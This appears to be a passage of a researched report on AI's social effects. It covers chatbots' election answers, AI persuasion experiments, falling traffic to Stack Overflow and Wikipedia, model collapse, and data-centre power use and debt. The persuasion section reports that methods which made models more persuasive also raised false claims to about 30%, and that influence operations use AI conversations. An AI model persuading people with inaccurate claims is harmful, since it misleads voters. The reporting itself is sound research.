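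Counting fakes also misses the harm done when people doubt real evidence. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that his opponent, Kamala Harris, had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at her rally. Jackson and Conroy report that she had not. A list of AI fakes would leave this episode out because the photograph was real. Yet the existence of AI made the accusation more believable, and such accusations become more believable as AI pictures improve.

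AI companies have tried to help by marking their models' output. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot, and a public tool that checks images for it. The tool can show that an image came from OpenAI, but it could not have cleared Harris, because an image without the watermark might have come from another company's model.

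### Voters who consult chatbots

Schneier and Sanders expected AI to spread through politics whether or not it worked well, because a single campaign or group that saw an advantage in automation would be enough. Voters began using it too. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

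The Pew Research Center got a much lower figure in October. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the elections. AP-NORC's figure is probably higher partly because it also counted people who only planned to use AI. By either measure, most voters did not consult a chatbot, but 8% of adults is about 20 million people.

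Most people who ask chatbots about politics seem to want facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis by Jonathan Nagler of New York University of collections of real conversations with Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% of the queries were political, and users asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to support.

Some voters ask AI how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two in the mayoral primary. She asked Claude for strategic voting options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Both Bass and Raman finished ahead of Pratt.

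### How often the answers were wrong

The largest test before the midterms, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. The testers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about every candidate in 63 close races. By late October they had collected more than 150,000 answers.

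Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, gives the interim results. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. The products differed widely on these questions:

| Product | Voting answers that were wrong or out of date |
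|---|---|
| Claude | One in three |
| Copilot | One in four |
| ChatGPT | One in ten |
| All seven products | 13.9% |

If each product gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. A voter could therefore avoid most of the errors by choosing a different chatbot, but few would know which one to choose.

The products also did worse in Spanish. They refused questions about voting or gave no usable answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

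Other tests gave very different error rates. Princeton researcher Kevin Greene found that chatbots and Google's AI summaries answered most questions about voting rules correctly 92% to 95% of the time, according to Bode and Groome. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a May study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%.

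These results conflict less than they seem to, because longer answers have more chances to include an error. Suppose a chatbot gets each fact right 95% of the time. An answer with one fact is wrong 5% of the time, but an answer with nine facts has at least one error 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). A voter who asks for a polling date is therefore less likely to be misinformed than one who asks for a guide to the whole ballot.

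Chatbots have probably improved at answering election questions. Burke (2024) reports in *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’* that election officials and AI experts rated more than half of popular chatbots' answers inaccurate and 40% harmful in early 2024. Later tests used different questions and standards, so comparing the figures does not show how fast chatbots improved. But States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, a 2026 study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, also found that accuracy was improving, although answers were often incomplete and failed to send voters to official sources.

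The complaint about wrong answers is about performance, and a chatbot that always gave the right deadline would resolve it. But a more capable model may not be enough. The States United Democracy Center points out that rules differ between states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election, so even an excellent model needs current local records. Election officials have those records, but Bode and Groome report that they and AI companies have little contact. Chatbots also depend on local and regional news outlets, which may publish less if their readers move to AI. These outlets supplied 17% of the citations in Gardner's test, more than national outlets did.

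Probably few people were misled in 2026. If 12% of adults each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about 7 adults in 1,000 would have received a misleading answer. This estimate doesn't account for people who asked more than one question or checked the answer elsewhere, and it treats the seven products as equally popular.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

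A chatbot that gets every date right could still influence how people vote. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this. In them, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with language models. The 707 issues were balanced between left and right, and the 17 base models ranged from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

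Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a discussion than when people read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

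Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about each person, which many people had feared, added less than half a point to their persuasive effect. Telling the model to use many facts and pieces of evidence worked better, and it also beat storytelling and moral appeals. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most. The chatbot drafted at least twelve replies each time and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

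The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points (GPT-4o, March 2025) |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
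| Ten times as much computing in training | +1.6 points | Increase, if later training is the same |

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The most persuasive combination of methods raised the effect to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims made with that combination were false.

The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have depended on false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true. A model that made many accurate claims might therefore persuade people just as well, which would resolve the complaint about falsehoods but not the worry about influence.

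### AI against expert debaters

In 2026 some of the same researchers compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially disagreed with the persuader's position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up agreeing with that position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders.

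The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their own earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. So its advantage came largely from how much it could say, and people might do better if they could speak for the same amount of time instead of typing.

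Concern about AI persuasion is a concern about social effects because it assumes that AI can persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the same later training, the larger ones persuaded people more, though size made no clear difference among models whose training the companies had completed themselves. A company or campaign can also train a model specifically to persuade, and the result with Llama suggests that it does not need a leading model to do so. An owner who steered a chatbot's answers would also have more influence if the model were more persuasive.

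### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

AI's ability to persuade can also make people better informed. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had thought that evidence rarely changes such beliefs.

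Chatbots also seem to counter election conspiracy theories without instructions to persuade anyone. Bode and Groome report that Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice tested six chatbots on such theories, and the chatbots rejected them. A voter who asks a chatbot about a rumour may therefore get better information from it than from the social media post that spread the rumour.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether a persuasive chatbot helps or harms depends on what its developers and users tell it to argue for.

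### From an experiment to an election

None of these experiments measured votes. A ten-point shift on a scale of agreement does not mean that 10% of people would vote differently, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees. Many people also have no firm opinion about a particular policy but may have supported the same party for decades.

The participants were paid and gave the model several minutes of attention. Hackenburg and colleagues call getting such attention the main obstacle outside a survey, because it is unclear whether people would choose to have long political discussions with AI. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side, perhaps from its own chatbot, and the effect would have weeks to fade before they voted.

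The effect of chatbot persuasion on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in an election with a million voters, 5% have a long conversation with a chatbot that favours one candidate, and 2% of those switch to that candidate. Those 1,000 people would change the margin between the two candidates by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, which is enough to change only a very close result. If half of the voters had such conversations and 4% of them switched, the margin would change by 4 points, enough to decide many elections.

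Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, and some ask about politics, so chatbots already have the audience that deepfakes lacked in 2024. Ordinary chatbots are not usually designed to win votes, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. AI persuasion may have the largest effect in local races and ballot measures, where people know less. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was greater among people who knew little about the issue.

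Some evidence suggests that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell a survey. In the last of the 2026 experiments, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did in the same kind of text conversation. But people agree more readily to give to a popular charity than to abandon a party. A campaign could test whether a chatbot changes votes by offering it to randomly chosen neighbourhoods and comparing the official results there with those elsewhere.

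## Websites whose readers moved to AI answers

Even correct AI answers can do harm by taking readers away from the websites that supplied the information, such as the local news outlets that chatbots cited to voters in 2026.

Most websites depend on visits. A newspaper sells advertising and subscriptions. Wikipedia asks its readers for donations and recruits some of them as editors. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, needs people who come for one answer and stay to write others. If a chatbot or search engine answers from a site's material, the reader saves time but the site loses the visit. The site may then produce less, leaving AI with less new material for later questions, which would make the deployment unsustainable.

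Before chatbots, Google's information boxes already showed facts from Wikipedia, which made visiting Wikipedia less necessary. Researchers have called this the "paradox of re-use". Language models extend this problem to almost any question.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow has lost nearly all its new questions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these monthly counts from the site's public database:

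| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions and vary with the date of the query. For example, PPC Land (2026) found 1,442 questions for July, while Cornelißen's later query found 1,175. These differences are small compared with the 99% fall since ChatGPT's release.

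Stack Overflow was already shrinking before November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* attributes part of the early decline to moderators, who closed duplicate and off-topic questions so readily that beginners struggled to ask anything. The number of questions asked each month fell by almost half between March 2014 and November 2022, with an average drop of about 940 from one month to the next. If it had kept falling at that rate, the site would still have received about 66,000 questions in September 2026. The old trend therefore explains at most about two-fifths of the fall since November 2022.

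That calculation can't show that AI caused the rest. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) was an early attempt to isolate ChatGPT's effect. It compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, in countries where ChatGPT was not officially available. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT did badly at the time. Anything that made people everywhere post less, such as a holiday, should have reduced posting on those four sites too.

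Posts on Stack Overflow (questions and answers) fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites over the six months after ChatGPT's release. The gap grew as more people adopted ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end. Weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in those six months, after falling by only about 7,000 a year since 2016. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites were probably using ChatGPT too. Nobody can extend the comparison to 2026, because models are now good at mathematics and people in Russia and China can use capable ones.

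The votes that users gave to posts hardly changed, so the average quality seems to have stayed about the same, though it might have risen if ChatGPT had taken over only the dull questions. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study with a more hopeful finding. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on familiar topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or roughly 1,672 a month. That pattern has not lasted, and the whole site now receives fewer questions a month than that increase.

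Researchers disagree about which users left. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time users posted only about 8% less than expected, while people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts cut back by about a fifth. Burtch and colleagues, in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), used a different comparison and found a sharp drop among new users. More recently, Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were leaving disproportionately, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Experts have less reason to write answers when fewer people will read them, so the decline may reinforce itself, even among people who never use AI.

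The company Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), it says that 64% of the developers it surveyed visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking harder questions and coming to check what an AI told them. The company also sells software that organises companies' internal knowledge, and has opened a site where AI agents can share solutions. It may well survive, but its business products can succeed without restoring the public exchange between programmers.

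That exchange does not seem to have moved elsewhere. *Coding Alone?*, a 2026 study of GitHub, found a weaker link than before between how much code people produce and how much they take part in public discussion there. Other people can't find an answer given in a private chat, correct it, or add that it stopped working in the next version of the software.

It is less clear whether AI's answers will suffer. Many of the models learned programming partly from Stack Overflow, and a programming tool released in 2026 will have few public questions and answers about it. But an agent can read the tool's documentation and source code, try a solution and see whether it runs, so programming may be one of the subjects where AI least needs new human answers. A model cannot learn what a city council decided last night by running code, so a local newspaper would be harder to replace.

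### Wikipedia, publishers and Google's summaries

Wikipedia is in a much better position than Stack Overflow. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, reported that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than in the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. The Foundation blamed generative AI and AI search summaries. It warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. In April 2026 it called the decline a "structural shift" rather than a passing one (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026).

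Some of the decline probably has other causes. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, published an analysis citing a 23% drop in visits between 2022 and 2025. Its author doubted that AI summaries were the main reason and pointed to a generational change. Undetected bots also make it hard to count human readers.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of AI Overviews, which Google places above its search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025, so the paper compares about 500,000 articles in English with the same articles in German, before and after May 2024. Monthly visits from search engines to the average English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or by 15.7%, while visits to the German versions fell by 10.8%.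 Dividing the 84.3% of search visits that English articles kept by the 89.2% that German ones kept gives a relative loss of about 5.5%. A comparison with French gave 4.8%.

Google's summaries reduced visits to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month, but most of the fall in search visits during 2024 also occurred in a language whose readers mostly did not see the summaries. Seasonal differences may explain some of that shared fall. The estimate understates the effect on people who saw a summary, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. An earlier version of the study put the loss at about 15%, a figure that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) still cites. Google objects to using search visits as the measure at all, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*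 (Southern, 2026).

It is also uncertain whether the loss of readers has led to a loss of editors yet. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier work that found that articles resembling ChatGPT's answers had lost more readers than others, but found weaker evidence that people edited them less.

The effect on individual searches is larger. In July 2025 the Pew Research Center published an analysis of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% when it did not. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* questions how much these figures show, because Google tends to summarise questions that have a short factual answer, and people might have clicked less on those anyway.

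A randomised trial has since dealt with that objection. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up. On searches that would have had a summary, this group clicked on ordinary results 0.61 times per search, compared with 0.38 times for people who saw the summaries, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, and the two groups behaved alike on the rest.

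Google replied to Pew that the total number of clicks it sends to websites had stayed about the same over the year, and that more of them were "quality clicks", from people who did not immediately go back. EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise* reports that Google also called the critical studies flawed. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that people were searching more than ever. If the number of searches grows enough, total clicks can stay the same even when each search produces fewer. But in the trial, people with summaries searched no more often than people without them, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks, at least over two weeks.

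Agarwal and Sen also found that people were just as satisfied with search without the summaries. This weakens the case that better search makes up for websites' losses, though a survey after two weeks might not detect small time savings.

Publishers report losses too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a trade group's survey in which the typical premium publisher received 10% fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. But some sites may gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments in Reddit communities after Google's summaries began to draw on them. Reddit seldom came near the top of ordinary results, but the summaries often link to it. The damage therefore depends partly on how a company designs its answers and which sites it shows.

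### Model collapse

If people write less in public and AI writes more, future models will learn from text that earlier models wrote. Some researchers feared that this would ruin them through model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose rare material and eventually quality.

Rare material disappears first when models train on other models' output. Suppose one article in a thousand mentions a certain disease. A model learns this frequency perfectly and writes a thousand new articles, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning the disease. There is about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of them does. If none does, a model trained only on those articles can't learn that the disease exists, and neither can any model trained only on its output. Common subjects survive because they appear many times in every batch.

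In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Later generations became worse at predicting real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round of training, later generations became only slightly worse.

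Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that nobody has to discard the real text, because the internet of 2022 still exists and AI output adds to it. They repeated the experiment with language models and with models that generate images and molecules. The models got worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but they did not collapse when the researchers added the output to all the earlier data.

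They also proved this for linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. If each generation replaces the data, every round adds the same amount of error, so after ten rounds the error is ten times as large. If the data accumulate, the new batch is half of the total in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. Each batch adds error in proportion to the square of its share, so the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original size (the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), however many rounds there are.

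Later work supports a middle position. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues considered developers who keep all the data but can train on only a fixed amount of it. Their models declined slowly instead of collapsing. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues found that in a simplified setting, even a small, constant share of poor synthetic data can eventually stop a larger dataset from helping. Both results assume that nobody checks the synthetic text, but developers do. For example, they train models on solutions to mathematics and programming problems that a computer has confirmed, which adds information the earlier model did not have. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model largely on synthetic data in 2024, and models have kept improving since, even though much of the new text online now comes from AI.

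Model collapse is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to get worse. Losing fresh sources is a separate problem. The remedy for collapse, an archive of old human writing, does not solve it because the archive contains nothing about a law passed or a drug approved this year.

### Paying for sources

AI companies have begun to pay some of the sources they use. OpenAI made agreements with Stack Overflow and Reddit in 2024. The Wikimedia Foundation charges companies such as Google and Meta, and slows access for some programs that copy its pages, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text for free, so these companies are paying for fast and reliable access.

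Licensing can replace lost advertising revenue, but it does not bring back volunteers. Stack Overflow receives the money for answers its users wrote. After the company announced the OpenAI deal, some users deleted or defaced their answers in protest, and it suspended several of those users. Licensing also favours large sites, because an AI company can do without any one small site, just as it can do without any one of the individual artists Narayanan described.

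Payment per crawl is meant to help smaller sites, and it requires no negotiation. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began testing a system in which a site sets the price a crawler must pay for each page. A low price may not make up for lost visits. Suppose a site earns $20 from every thousand visits, and AI answers reduce its visits by 300,000 a month, a loss of $6,000. If AI crawlers read 10,000 of its pages that month, the site would have to charge 60 cents a page to make up the loss. At one cent a page, it would get $100. A crawler may copy a page once and use it to answer thousands of people, so a payment for each answer would match the loss more closely, but only the AI company knows how often it uses a page.

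A site also has to be able to refuse access, which is hard when some crawlers are disguised as ordinary readers. Google introduced its summaries using the same crawler that lists pages in its search results, so a site that blocks that crawler would also disappear from those results, which few sites can risk. Agarwal and Sen report that British regulators have suggested letting publishers opt out of the summaries. This would give publishers some bargaining power, but one that opts out alone may lose its place to a rival that stays in.

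AI companies can also hire people to write material that they can no longer get from the web. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to produce and grade training material, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. This is probably the best of the three remedies for the models, because a company can order exactly the material its model lacks. The company can also see where its model fails, since users now ask the model the questions they once asked in public.

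Paying specialists to produce training material is the worst option for everyone else, because the company owns the work and other people cannot read it, correct it or train a competing model on it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that private access to users' questions and feedback already gives the leading companies an advantage over newcomers, and that this advantage grows as public sources shrink. Better training material would also improve the models' answers, giving people even less reason to visit the sites that remain.

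## The electricity and debt behind data centres

AI companies need electricity and money for data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run their models. Critics say that data centres raise other people's electricity bills and add to climate change, and that companies are borrowing more than AI will ever earn back.

A shortage of electricity or capital, unlike the curl project's shortage of volunteers' time, raises prices. Higher prices encourage power companies to build plants and investors to lend, so the shortage need not last. But the people who pay for the expansion may not be the ones who benefit from it.

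### Forecasts of electricity use

Forecasts about computers and electricity have been wrong in both directions. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted the machines and found that all the country's office and network equipment used about 2% of its electricity.

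In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in *Science* that the amount of computing in the world's data centres grew to about six and a half times its 2010 level by 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%, to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough for roughly 95,000 American homes for a year. Electricity use rose so little because servers had become more efficient and companies had moved their work from small server rooms to large data centres, which waste less power on cooling.

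That period of flat demand has ended. Berkeley Lab reported in December 2024 that American data centres' electricity use had tripled over the past decade. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published by the International Energy Agency in April 2026, use by all data centres worldwide grew by 17% in 2025, and use by those built for AI grew by 50%. The main projections are:

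| Source | Area | Projection for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | World | 945 TWh in 2030 |
| IEA, 2026 | World | 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | United States | 6.7% to 12% of electricity by 2028 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2026 | United States | 9.5% to 15.3% of electricity by 2030 |

The newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in* points out that the IEA's projection changed little in a year. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) puts data centres' share of US electricity use in 2030 at 11.8% in its central estimate. The current share is about 4.5%, according to *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

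Data centres would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. The IEA expects their emissions to double by 2035 and reach about 2% of the electricity sector's total. The local effects are much larger because companies build data centres close together. Data centres used about a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023.

### Why the forecasts diverge

AI's electricity use is the number of tasks multiplied by the average energy per task. If energy per task falls to a sixth of its current level while the number of tasks rises tenfold, electricity use rises by about two-thirds (10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67). Someone who considered only efficiency would expect a large fall, while someone who considered only growth would expect a tenfold rise.

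Small errors also compound. Suppose energy per task falls threefold every year. The total after five years then depends heavily on how fast use grows:

| Yearly growth in use | Electricity use after five years |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.4 times today's |
| 3 times | The same as today's |
| 3.5 times | 2.2 times today's |
| 4 times | 4.2 times today's |

Nobody can forecast AI use this precisely, partly because tasks differ so much in the energy they need. The IEA says that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and that a simple text question now typically takes less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. If people replaced every ordinary internet search with such a question, the total would be under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. The electricity behind people's own short questions is therefore a very small part of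 the problem. But making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy.

Efficiency can also increase use by making AI cheap enough for new purposes. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI data centres used 50% more electricity, they did roughly fifteen times as much work. The figure is rough because some of the electricity went into training and the mix of tasks changed. Growth in AI use has so far more than cancelled the energy saved per task, whereas extra driving cancels only part of the fuel saved by more efficient cars.

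Berkeley Lab avoids some of this uncertainty by estimating power demand from planned shipments of computers to data centres. Shortages of chips and grid connections also limit how fast companies can build in the next few years, which may be why the IEA's projection has been steady. Few orders extend beyond 2030, so forecasters have to guess how efficiency and use will change after that.

### Household bills

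Data centres have raised American household bills by a modest amount on average. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimate that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised electricity prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour for homes and $5.40 for industrial customers (reported in Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). A typical American home uses about 10.5 megawatt-hours a year, so it would pay about $18 more a year.

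An MIT working paper found a larger effect, a 2.1% increase in residential rates, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At July 2026 prices, that would cost the same home about $40 a year.

A Cornell study in *Nature Energy* examined who paid for new grid equipment. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that the growth of data centres added $8.25 billion to infrastructure costs on four large American grids in 2025. Data centres paid 38% of this, and the remaining $5.13 billion fell largely on residents. That would be about $40 per household if spread across all roughly 130 million American households, but the four grids serve only some of them.

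Local effects differ widely from these averages. The Cornell researchers estimated that data centres had raised the wholesale prices that power suppliers pay by almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Household bills rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover power lines and other costs. Lower-income and rural households bore a disproportionate share of the burden, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

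A new data centre can also make electricity cheaper. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, and the IEA compares a grid to an airline route, where a reliable supply of passengers allows lower fares. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 TWh, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that uses another 2 TWh cuts this to 8.3 cents if the existing equipment can supply it. If the grid needs new equipment costing $400 million a year, the price rises to 11.7 cents. The effect on neighbours therefore depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and on who pays for new equipment, which regulators can decide.

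Better AI would not settle that question, and it could raise prices if companies built more data centres to meet the extra demand. Carlini expects AI companies with more valuable models to outbid their neighbours for power. Data centre costs suggest they could easily afford to. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 200-megawatt data centre costs $8.2 billion to build, including $5.6 billion for computers. If the computers last five years and everything else lasts twenty, this comes to about $1.25 billion a year. Electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour would add about $140 million a year. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the total by only about a tenth, but it could double a household's bill.

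### How companies pay for data centres

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of their profits. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, reports that investment by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would for the first time be more than their operations bring in. For the United States, he projects $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, this would be larger than the building of America's railroads, highways or telecommunications networks.

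The companies that run the largest data centres, often called hyperscalers, increasingly rely on other people's money. They sell bonds, and they also rent data centres that outside investors own. In these rental deals, a separate company borrows to build the data centre and the hyperscaler signs a long lease, which keeps much of the debt off the hyperscaler's books. Lenders agree because they trust the hyperscaler to pay the rent.

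Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a huge data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta rents the site on leases that start at four years, but has guaranteed investors a minimum value if it leaves early. If AI disappointed and Meta left, Meta could owe a large sum that does not look like ordinary debt today.

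These arrangements let more people share the risk, but they make it harder to see who would lose money. Many of the projects depend on the same few tenants, and their computers could become obsolete before the owners have repaid the loans. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, judged the risks to financial stability moderate. It added that the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

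### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, which runs on Nvidia's chips.

Deals in which a supplier invests in its own customer can be sensible, since the supplier may understand the customer's business better than a bank does. But they can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips. The chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If the AI company sells enough of its services, the deal turns out to be an ordinary investment. If it fails, the chipmaker loses its investment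 and a large customer at the same time.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was concerned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. It also said that AI investment had supported global growth and that the British financial system had been resilient so far.

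Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Hyperscalers' potential exposure is just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). They would not have to pay all of this at once, and some of the guarantees may never cost them anything.

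### Can revenue grow fast enough?

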